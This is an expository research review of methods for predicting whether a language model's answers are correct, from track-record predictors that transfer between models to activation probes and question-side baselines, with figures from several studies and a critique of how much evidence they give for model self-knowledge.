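The eight-target predictor, a Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on its own record and those of seven other models, judged Qwen3-8B's answers with 83.4% accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 81.4% after training only on its own record. Both predictors had access to the same self-knowledge, if there was any, so the difference isn't evidence against self-knowledge. It shows that other models' records help a model to predict itself.

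The predictor was not especially good at judging its own answers. Its AUROC was 0.867 on its own answers (Qwen3-8B) and averaged 0.866 across all eight targets. This is better evidence, but still weak, because some models' answers are easier to judge than others'.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the predictor on two models that were not in its training data:

| Predictor | Phi-3-mini: accuracy | Phi-3-mini: AUROC | Qwen3-32B: accuracy | Qwen3-32B: AUROC |
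|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own P(True) | 68.2% | 0.643 | 87.0% | 0.861 |
| Predictor trained on this target | 78.7% | 0.853 | 87.3% | 0.876 |
| Eight-target predictor | 80.0% | 0.876 | 87.1% | 0.877 |

The eight-target predictor, trained without any answers from Phi models, did better on Phi-3-mini than a predictor trained on close to 10,000 of them. On Qwen3-32B, the two predictors were about equal, and Qwen3-32B's own P(True) was nearly as good without any training.

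This kind of transfer may be weaker when the new target is much stronger than the old ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the right answer from a pair written by the same model. The answers came from weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. All the judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse when they judged the stronger models' answers.

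Judges trained on the stronger models' answers consistently did better on them, so outdated training data was at least part of the problem. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would lower any judge's score. Scores fell much less when judges went from stronger models to weaker ones. A developer who wants to predict whether a new, more capable model's answers are correct should probably collect some of its graded answers, even if a general predictor already works well on older models.

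Prediction also transfers between models on tasks that aren't about correctness. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), models trained to answer questions about a target model's behaviour had no consistent advantage when they were the target. The answering model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was answering about itself.

### Moving to a new dataset

Xiao and colleagues then took the eight-target predictor trained on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, where the questions have short answers and no multiple-choice options.

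| Predictor tested on TriviaQA | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, trained on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Eight targets, trained on MMLU | 82.8% | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same predictor after recalibration | 84.4% | 0.896 | 0.031 |

Its ability to rank answers transferred almost completely to TriviaQA, where its AUROC was only about 0.01 below the 0.905 of an eight-target predictor trained on that dataset. Its probabilities transferred less well, with a calibration error more than four times that of the TriviaQA-trained predictor.

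Recalibration fixed most of this. The experimenters used 5% of the new dataset, roughly 700 graded answers, to fit a smooth curve from the predictor's stated confidence to the actual share of correct answers. For example, if answers that received 0.9 were right only 80% of the time, the curve would lower 0.9 to 0.8. The AUROC stayed at 0.896 because the order of the answers hardly changed. Training on both datasets together improved accuracy and AUROC on each but made calibration on TriviaQA slightly worse.

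A model's track record can sometimes improve predictions about its answers without any training. For each new answer, Xiao and colleagues searched the target model's record for the five most similar examples and put them in the prompt with their grades. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.1% when judging Llama3.1-8B, and from 80.7% to 83.3% when judging Gemma3-27B. Qwen3-8B didn't benefit, and it got worse at judging Llama3.1-8B. The gains may not come from learning about the target, because a graded answer to a similar question can also provide information about the subject, so five examples from a different model's record might have helped just as much.

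### Answering only when the predictor is confident

In selective prediction, a system withholds answers that are likely to be wrong. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a target gets 780 of 1,000 questions right. If the system gives every answer, coverage is 100% and risk is 22%. If it gives only the 600 answers with the highest confidence, and 30 of those are wrong, coverage falls to 60% and risk to 5%. A better predictor ranks more of the wrong answers below the correct ones, so the system can answer more questions at the same risk.

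Xiao and colleagues report that, for Llama3-70B at a risk of 5%, the eight-target predictor gave 30.0% more coverage than the target's own P(True) and 10.8% more than a one-target predictor. Llama3-70B's P(True) was a weak baseline because it was close to guessing on MMLU, so the 10.8% gain is a better measure of what the other seven targets' records contribute.

The predictor takes about an eighth of a second per answer, compared with 2.6 seconds for the method that puts five past examples in the prompt. But it needs the target model's response, so it can't save the computation used to generate a bad answer. A router would have to use the weaker version that doesn't see the answer.

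### What the steps can't separate

The credit each input gets depends on the order in which inputs are removed. Suppose a target hedges on exactly the questions that look hard. The question and the wording then give a predictor the same information, so whichever it receives second seems worthless. Xiao and colleagues used only one order, so their figures show how much each input adds to the ones before it. Inputs that overlap could get quite different figures in another order.

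The steps also mix some of the sources they are meant to separate. A predictor can answer the question silently, so the question-only score already includes some world knowledge. The answer letter could help for reasons unrelated to the subject, for example if a target tends to choose C when guessing.

MMLU probably makes world knowledge look more important than it would be on other tasks. Its questions list the right answer among the options, so a predictor with knowledge of the subject can check the chosen letter directly. For a difficult proof that the predictor couldn't have written, the final answer would be less informative, and the predictor would have to rely more on the target's record and on the reasoning it can follow. Xiao and colleagues also ran their evaluation on Spider, where models write database queries, but the letter-only step requires multiple-choice questions.

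A target model may have self-knowledge even when an outside predictor does well. The best predictor in the main experiment misjudged 18% of Llama3.1-8B's answers, and Llama could have had useful information about some of those. An experimenter could test this by checking whether adding the target's own estimate makes the outside predictions more accurate.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a check of this kind for models' behaviour on a range of evaluations. The average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a target model's behaviour better than the target's own predictions did (scores of 0.35 and 0.24). After the part explained by the models' average behaviour was removed, direct self-reports correlated with the target's behaviour at only 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.14). Even a clearly positive correlation would have been "necessary but not sufficient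 for self-knowledge", because a model might read the test items in a useful way that the other models did not share.

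## Predicting success from a model's internal state before it answers

A target model's internal state may contain a sign that it is about to fail, even if that sign never appears in its output. A predictor that uses only text can't detect the sign, and asking the model for its confidence won't reveal it. A probe might detect it by reading the model's activations at the end of the question, before the answer begins.

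*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives a reason to examine a model's internal state. Instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. On questions where this stated confidence was close to useless, probes of the internal state had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness. It doesn't show that this information is specific to the target model, because activations also contain information about the question. It also doesn't show that the model can use or state the information, because the probe is a separate classifier trained on graded answers, and the model may contain nothing equivalent. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), probes could decode correctness even at locations where changing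 the activations had no effect on the model's stated confidence.

### A direction for correct answers

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a very simple signal in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They put TriviaQA questions to each model, saved its activations at the last token of each question and graded its answers. They then averaged the activations separately for the questions it got right and the questions it got wrong. The "correctness direction" is the difference between the two averages:

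w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A new question with activations h gets a score for how far it lies along this direction from μ, the midpoint of the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question at (2.5, 4) scores +0.5, so it looks slightly more like the questions the model gets right. Its unusual second number doesn't affect the score, because both groups have the same average there.

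The method needs little data, even though real activations have thousands of numbers. About 160 questions were enough to find a useful direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set. Scores were poor in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of each model.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues then applied the trivia direction, unchanged, to other kinds of question. They compared it with an assessor that received only an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes to represent the question's meaning. They also asked each target for its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

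| Test questions | Probe on activations | Assessor on question embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
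| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models. The assessor had the target model's track record but no access to its internal state, so information from the question was enough to do better than this probe on familiar kinds of question.

The probe usually did better than the assessors on new kinds of question, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take as evidence that it detects a signal of the model's competence beyond the question's meaning. But the probe and the assessors differ in method as well as input. The assessors used logistic regression or decision trees, which can more easily fit quirks of the trivia questions than a difference of two averages can. An embedding is also a weak baseline for what can be predicted without access to the model's activations. A fairer comparison would use a probe on another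 model's activations, as Ashuach and colleagues later did.

Among Mistral 7B's correct answers, the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. A probe that has learned to recognise famous names would also rank them first, and whether a name is famous can be known without access to Mistral's internal state.

Some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt required an answer, and these questions had lower scores than the ones the models attempted and got wrong. Training counted both as failures, so the labels alone don't explain the difference. The direction therefore seems to track something like confidence that at least correlates with the models' behavior.

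The directions failed on GSM8K because they did not transfer from other datasets. Directions trained and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well, but those from the smaller, specialised datasets were mostly unrelated to one another. If the models had one general signal that they were about to answer correctly, the directions should have been more similar. Some of them probably reflect cues that happen to accompany correct answers in one dataset.

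### Hard for students or hard for the model

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems and investigated what kind of difficulty the probes detect. Their main dataset has about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, with difficulty ratings calculated from students' results. They estimated each model's own success rate on a problem from repeated attempts, 50 for the Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that can reason at low, medium or high effort.

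They trained one probe to predict the student ratings and another to predict the model's success rate, both from the model's activations before it wrote anything. The scores below are rank correlations, which equal 1 when the predicted order of the problems matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated. The word-based predictor uses only how often each word appears in the problem, giving more weight to rarer words.

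| Prediction | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Student difficulty, words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The activations predicted how well students would do better than how well the model itself would do. Noise explains some of this gap, since five attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate, but the gap is also large for the Qwen models, which had 50 attempts.

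These results support a model-specific signal without comparing the target with another model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that, at every level of effort, the probe was better than the student ratings at predicting whether GPT-OSS's most common answer over five attempts would be right. If the activations contained only information about general difficulty, the ratings should have predicted the model's failures at least as well as the probe did. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the ratings also fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as effort increased.

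But students are a poor substitute for other language models. A tedious calculation may be hard for students and easy for any recent model, so the signal could reflect difficulty for language models in general rather than for GPT-OSS in particular. The probe also learned from GPT-OSS's past results, which the student ratings don't reflect. The word-based predictor learned from the same results, and the probe beat it by 0.15 to 0.19. This is better evidence that activations add information, although word counts are about the simplest basis for a prediction that doesn't use activations.

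Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute the fall from 0.58 to 0.40 to longer reasoning, which they think makes the success signal harder to extract. This is plausible because more can happen during longer reasoning that the model's starting state doesn't determine. However, the word-based score fell by almost the same amount, from 0.42 to 0.25. As the model solves more problems, more of them probably tie at five out of five, so there are fewer differences in score for any predictor to predict.

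In a second test, on other mathematics datasets, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. A small neural network trained on the same activations still scored 0.76, which suggests that the signal was still present but harder to extract with a linear probe. I would not put much weight on this result, because on the AMC problems the same kind of network did far worse than the linear probe, with a correlation of 0.11. The AUROCs are also averages over three datasets, one of which has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS missed just two of those at high effort, so a third of the average depends on how the predictor ranks two failures.

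The choice of outside predictor matters for code as well. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone. The gap is large partly because prompt length is a weak baseline. In the programming tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the word-based predictor came closer to the probe for one Qwen model, scoring 0.86 to the probe's 0.91, and did slightly better than the probe for a distilled DeepSeek model, scoring 0.83 to 0.81.

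A router can use these probes regardless of what information they pick up. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one for each of five model settings and sent each problem to the setting whose predicted success, minus a penalty for cost, was highest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the best setting's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost.

### When a wrong answer looks like recall

On factual questions, a probe may detect that the model is recalling something, whether or not what it recalls is correct. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had two models complete 12,293 sentences built from a database of facts. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that has no information about her may guess "Portland". For Barack Obama, it may wrongly answer "Chicago", a city to which he has strong ties.

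To separate these cases, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. They called a wrong answer "associated", like Chicago, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated", like Portland, if it was smaller. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated wrong ones and 7,381 unassociated wrong ones.

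The table gives AUROCs for telling each kind of wrong answer from correct ones.

| Predictor for Llama-3-8B | Unassociated wrong answers | Associated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A failed recall does seem to leave a trace in the model's internal state, much as Ashuach and colleagues suggested it might. But page views, which require no access to any model, are nearly as good at finding unassociated errors. This is because Llama fails to recall facts about obscure people, and page views are a public measure of obscurity.

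Associated errors are the ones for which private information would be most useful, since page views don't help at all. The probes did only modestly better. An overall score can hide this weakness, because 84% of Llama's wrong answers were unassociated. If a single probe matched both of the last-token scores, its AUROC on the natural mixture would be

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resemblance between correct answers and associated errors comes from the definition, which selects errors that rely on the subject as heavily as correct answers do. As a check that doesn't depend on the blocked connection, they corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token, and the two kinds of answer again responded alike. Still, 0.69 is above chance, so the activations contain some information that separates them. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language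 Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It finds directions, active before the answer, that separate facts a model will recall correctly from facts it will get wrong, and it argues that the errors aren't confined to unfamiliar names.

### Two attempts at the same question

A stricter control has the model attempt the same question several times and tests whether the probe scores the correct attempts above the incorrect ones. The probe can't use the question's difficulty to tell them apart, because it is the same for every attempt.

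Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how the usual AUROC mixes this comparison with an easier one:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these success rates gives every attempt at the first question 0.9 and every attempt at the second 0.1. Of the 100 right–wrong pairs, it orders 81 correctly, ties on 18 and orders one incorrectly, for a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its AUROC within each question is 0.5. With only one attempt per question, λ is zero, so the pooled score doesn't measure how well a predictor separates right from wrong attempts at the same question.

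This within-question control doesn't work on activations from before the first token, because they are identical for every attempt at the same prompt. The studies that use it take activations from the beginning of the response instead. A within-question score of 0.5 doesn't rule out self-knowledge. A model's chance of success on a question is a fact about that model, and an internal sign of it would be the same on every attempt, so it couldn't separate correct attempts from incorrect ones.

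Bulut fixed the main test in advance. Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, two small models that reason before answering, attempted 89 problems from MATH, 17 of which were for the final test. The baseline predictor received each problem's difficulty level and topic, simple features of its text, and which model was answering. The full predictor also received 15 measurements, taken from the first 512 tokens, of the model's uncertainty about each next token and the movement of its activations. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.054 to 0.167. Bulut therefore detected no gain over the baseline, but the test was too small to rule out a useful one.

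A larger, more informative analysis used public data on 128 MATH problems, with 256 attempts at each by a distilled DeepSeek model. A probe on the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a result that an earlier study had reported as an early sign of success. When Bulut applied the same probe within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, it scored 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527). The probe had apparently learned which problems the model tends to fail, but nothing about how a particular attempt was going.

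Bulut later found an exception in three of the 22 problems, where a probe fitted to each problem alone could separate right from wrong attempts at four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of the three, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, as if the model had answered without reasoning. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a clearer signal within questions. The looped model, Ouro-RLTT, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. It answered logic questions that gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read activations over the first 48 tokens of responses that hadn't yet stated an answer.

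On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Question difficulty accounted for much of this gap. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a baseline combining token probabilities with simple features of the question scored 0.681, and activations alone scored 0.683. Adding the activations to the baseline raised its score to 0.734, but the interval for the gain included zero (−0.006 to 0.109). Adding only the activations from the end of the prompt raised it to 0.709, so the model's state before answering contributed little beyond difficulty.

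When comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of pairs (interval 64% to 83%). That is well above chance, but there were only 73 pairs from 43 questions. The same test was inconclusive on GSM8K (53%) and on a related version of the model (57%).

Even on the logic questions, a simple classifier that read only the words of the same 48 tokens picked the correct attempt in 75% of the pairs, so the prediction didn't require access to the model's internal state. Kirin also found that wrong attempts usually reached their answer sooner, and that the probe did little better than chance on pairs where the wrong attempt didn't. The probe may have been detecting how quickly an attempt moved toward an answer, which an outsider could see in the text.

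### From an internal signal to stated confidence

A model's activations can contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.502 on TriviaQA, while a probe trained on trivia questions scored 0.804. On simple arithmetic, however, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.913 and the trivia-trained probe 0.835, so stated confidence can sometimes reflect information that such a probe misses.

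A gap in calibration is weaker evidence that a model's stated probabilities leave out information it contains, because rescaling can often close the gap. Sarfati and colleagues compared probabilities from a probe on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model with those the model stated. The calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model, mostly because the model was overconfident when it stated probabilities above 0.5.

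*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a sharper separation between a model's internal state and its stated confidence. Probes could detect that the model was continuing a computation from corrupted input, but its stated confidence depended on whether the final output looked plausible.

Researchers have to look at a model's decisions for evidence that it uses an internal signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B just before it chose an answer to multiple-choice questions. The model's activations predicted both its stated confidence and the confidence implied by its token probabilities, and its decisions to abstain followed both. But the activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and any information they held about correctness beyond these confidence measures did not help predict abstention. The model was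 acting on its confidence, and there was no sign that it had better information about whether it was right. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the activations contained almost no information about either kind of confidence. This fits the idea that the model has to try the question silently before it has any confidence to act on.

Training can teach a model to act on some internal signals. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions it would otherwise answer with an unassociated error, a kind that probes could easily detect. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse on associated errors, which probes could not easily detect, it refused only 33% of new cases.

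*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fine-tunes reasoning models to state the scores of a calibrated probe. The models can then report these estimates without the probe, but they may have learned to produce them from the text of the question and their own reasoning, without using the internal state that the probe reads. Fine-tuning a different model on the same text and scores, as in the test by Binder and colleagues, would help show whether the original models use that state.

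## How much of a model's success is common to all models

A predictor that sees only the question can still forecast whether a particular model will answer it correctly. The same questions tend to be hard for different language models, so the predictor can rely on general information about models.

Suppose a target model gets 90 of 100 geography questions right, but only 50 of 100 sports questions. A predictor hasn't seen the target's results, but it has seen those of another model that is also better at geography. It gives all the geography questions one score and all the sports questions a lower one. There are 8,400 ways to pair one of the target's 140 right answers with one of its 60 wrong ones. The predictor orders 4,500 of these pairs correctly, ties on 3,400 and gets 500 backwards. Counting each tie as half correct, its AUROC is 0.74. The target could predict its own success the same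 way and also score 0.74, without any self-knowledge.

### Three shortcuts in the question

Seo and colleagues describe three main shortcuts that let a probe predict success from question-side information alone, without using information specific to the target model, which they call model-side information.

First, an answer key can be incomplete. ParaRel, a set of factual questions, includes "What field does Daniel Bernoulli work in?" and lists only "physics" as correct. Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, but a grader using this key marks "mathematics" wrong. A probe trained on such labels can learn to predict failure whenever a question asks for someone's field of work. Questions in Mintaka, another factual set, include details that leave only one possible answer.

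A probe can also use a question's topic as a shortcut. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, the probe can predict failure on every history question, but it will then be wrong on any questions about Abraham Lincoln that the model can answer. Llama-3-8B's success rates on the different ParaRel topics tended towards 0 or 1, so a probe that detected only the topic could do well.

The format of a question also affects accuracy. On Mintaka, Llama-3-8B got 73% of yes/no questions right, but 40% of questions with a numerical answer. Guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right, so a probe can use the format to predict correctness without any information about what the model knows.

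Seo and colleagues list several more shortcuts, such as questions whose answers change over time ("How old is Barack Obama?"), and expect that others remain undiscovered. They therefore try to estimate the combined effect of all the shortcuts without finding each one.

### Estimating what the question gives away

Their estimate, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), is the score of a predictor that has no access to the target's internal state. The predictor is a small neural network trained to predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer a question correctly from an embedding of the question. The embedding comes from Sentence-BERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters.

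A second network of the same design trains on Llama's own activations at the point where its answer begins. Seo and colleagues assume that Sentence-BERT captures the topic and format of a question about as well as Llama does, but is too small to know many facts. The difference between the two scores should then be the model-side part:

model-side part ≈ score from Llama's activations − AQE

The table gives AUROCs for four datasets, each with a second version that removes some of the shortcuts. Questions in HotpotQA combine several facts, and those in Explain require a longer explanation of a person, place or other subject.

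| Test questions | AQE | Llama's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar topics | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, all questions | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no yes/no or numerical questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, all questions | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
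| Explain, familiar topics | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

The differences use unrounded scores. For Mintaka with all questions included, Seo and colleagues report a difference of 0.085, which doesn't match their AQE. For HotpotQA with all questions included, they report two AQE values, 0.701 and 0.684, and use the lower one for their reported difference of 0.122.

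On familiar ParaRel topics, predicting from only the question and Llama's track record gives an AUROC of 0.826 (the AQE), and using Llama's activations adds only 0.062. On new topics, the AQE falls by 0.25 and the score from Llama's activations falls by 0.18. Much of the probe's original success therefore came from learning which topics Llama does badly on. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the AQE on familiar topics was higher, at 0.860, and the score from its activations was 0.899.

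The difference grew in three of the four datasets when shortcuts were unavailable, and Seo and colleagues infer that probes then make more use of model-side information. That can't be quite right for ParaRel, where only the test questions changed and the probe had the same training data in both versions. The difference probably grew there because the topic cues stopped working, which hurt Sentence-BERT more since it had little other information. On Explain, the difference fell by more than half. The result for HotpotQA depends on the measure, since without comparison questions the activation probe was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than Sentence-BERT (76.3% and 76.0%).

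### Do the two parts add up?

The subtraction is valid only if question-side and model-side contributions add up to the total. Seo and colleagues don't test this, but their results can be used to check it. They calculate the model's confidence from its probabilities for the first token of the answer, and argue that this confidence is nearly pure model-side information because a single number can't hold much about the question.

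On familiar ParaRel topics, this confidence has an AUROC of 0.710, which is 0.210 above guessing. The AQE is 0.326 above guessing. If the two contributions added up, a predictor with both would score

0.5 + 0.210 + 0.326 = 1.036

An AUROC can't exceed 1, and a network that received both Llama's activations and its confidence scored only 0.888, so the two contributions must overlap. If Llama is unsure about most questions on a topic and gets most of them wrong, then the topic and the uncertainty predict the same errors.

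The subtraction assigns all of this overlap to the question. It puts the model-side part at 0.062, although confidence is worth 0.210 on its own. Seo and colleagues describe the AQE as based on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit between factors that work together. A full Shapley value averages what each factor adds over every possible order, whereas they use only the order in which the question comes first. With both orders, the calculation is

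model-side: ½ (0.210 + 0.062) = 0.136

question-side: ½ (0.326 + 0.178) = 0.252

These add up to 0.388, the difference between guessing (0.5) and 0.888. The model-side share of that difference is now 35%, up from 16%. This estimate is rough because it uses confidence as a proxy for all model-side information.

The subtraction can also overestimate the model-side part, because Sentence-BERT is a weak outside predictor. In experiments by Cheang and colleagues, Wikipedia page views predicted one kind of factual error almost as well as a probe did. With only 22.7 million parameters, Sentence-BERT is unlikely to encode how famous many people are, but Llama's activations probably reflect it. The subtraction would count this as model-side information, even though a larger model could infer it from the question. The difference is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on self-knowledge.

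Seo and colleagues' most promising signal is Llama's confidence when told to answer in one word. On new ParaRel topics, this instruction raised the AUROC of Llama's confidence from 0.595 to 0.731, slightly better than the probe on its activations. The instruction changes what the first token measures. When asked to explain "Breaking Dawn", Llama would normally start by repeating the title, which requires no knowledge of the book. When limited to one word, its top choice was the start of "Twilight", the name of the series, which it had to recall. The signal evidently depends on more than familiar topics. It is still unclear whether it is self-knowledge, because Seo and colleagues didn't test whether another model's one-word confidence would predict Llama's success equally well.

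### Labels that never depend on the model

Some tests give each question the same label for every model, so they have no model-specific part to estimate. Seo and colleagues make this criticism of SelfAware, the dataset that Yin and colleagues built to test whether models recognise unanswerable questions. The question "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labelled "unanswerable" whether the model has 1 billion or 70 billion parameters and however much it knows about mountains, and the label would be the same for a person.

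In Seo and colleagues' notation, the correct prediction k is then a function of question-side information alone:

k = φ(s_Q)

A perfect score on SelfAware requires only good reading comprehension. A quick check for any test of self-knowledge is to replace the target model with another and see whether any labels change. No labels would change on SelfAware, but many would on ParaRel, because each ParaRel label records whether a particular model answered correctly, even if a probe can predict many of the labels from the topic.

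### Do models know which subjects they are good at?

*Strangers to Themselves* tests more recent models and uses other models' results as the outside baseline. Six of its twelve entries are small or medium-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with reasoning off and with reasoning at low effort. Most of the paper's nine evaluations concern behaviour, such as lying under pressure, but one measures whether answers are correct.

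In this capability evaluation, each model answered 20 MMLU questions in each of 57 subjects. The predictor then estimated the model's accuracy in each subject, with 23 subjects held back for the final test. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy.

In the most informative version, the model gets the exact questions one at a time and estimates its chance of answering each correctly. Its prediction for the subject is the average of its 20 estimates. The experimenters also asked for the same estimates about "capable AI agents in general".

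| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the target's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target, from a description of the subject | +0.06 |
| Target, from the exact questions | +0.43 |
| Target, from the exact questions, about AI in general | +0.40 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | +0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured accuracy | +0.83 |

Asking about AI in general worked almost as well as asking the target about itself. The other models' predictions about themselves worked much better, but the comparison slightly favors them because averaging several predictions cancels out some of their errors. When each model's predictions were used separately, they correlated on average at +0.43 with the model's own accuracy and +0.40 with other models' accuracy, a self-advantage of 0.03. The self-advantage had been 0.17 on the subjects used to develop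 the methods, and the experimenters wrongly predicted before the final test that it would hold up.

An additional experiment on the development subjects suggests that the earlier advantage came from models silently trying the questions before predicting. The six smaller models saw the exact questions and predicted how a named model would do. Their predictions correlated at +0.41 with the results when the named model was the predictor itself, and at +0.21 when it was another model. This gap need not reflect self-knowledge, because the predictions about other models fitted the predictor's own results better (+0.28) than the named model's (+0.21). The predictors probably based their estimates on their own attempts, whichever model the prompt named.

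When the models received only a description of each subject, this difference nearly disappeared. The correlations were +0.16 when models predicted their own accuracy and +0.15 when they predicted other models' accuracy. All five other models predicted Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy better than Llama predicted its own.

### How much there was to know

These results would be strong evidence against self-knowledge if the models had very different strengths. To find out whether they did, *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much of the variation in a model's results is specific to that model:

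model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the target's results and the average results of the other models. The noise ceiling, c, is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the measurement noise. This noise is large because each subject has only 20 questions. A model that is right 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90% on a set of 20.

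The squared correlation is the proportion of variation that two sets of results have in common. For capability, r_pool is 0.83 and the model-specific share is about 0.04, which implies a ceiling of about 0.847:

1 − (0.83 / 0.847)² = 1 − 0.96 = 0.04

Without the correction for noise, the share would be 1 − 0.83² = 0.31. Most of the apparent differences between the models' strengths therefore probably came from chance in a small sample.

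The result is sensitive to the ceiling. If c were 0.90, the share would be 0.15. The true ceiling may well be higher than the estimate, because the experimenters calculated noise as if every question in a subject were equally hard. All the models answered the same 20 questions, and some of those were probably easy or hard for all of them, so chance would affect the scores less than the calculation assumes. The experimenters use the shares mainly to rank evaluations, and the capability result is clear enough for that, since it is the lowest of the nine.

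A share of 0.04 makes self-knowledge very hard to detect. Suppose a model knew exactly how its strengths differed from other models', but nothing about which subjects were hard in general. Its predictions would correlate with its true accuracy at √0.04, or 0.2, and with its measured accuracy at about 0.2 × 0.847 = 0.17. With 23 subjects, unrelated numbers often have a correlation of that size by chance. A model with perfect self-knowledge could look as if it had none, so failing to find an advantage on this evaluation is only weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge.

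The capability results also concern accuracy over groups of questions. Two models that each miss five of 20 history questions have the same accuracy in history, even if they miss different questions. The share of 0.04 therefore doesn't mean that models get the same questions right. Models should differ more on individual questions, which would leave more variation for self-knowledge to explain.

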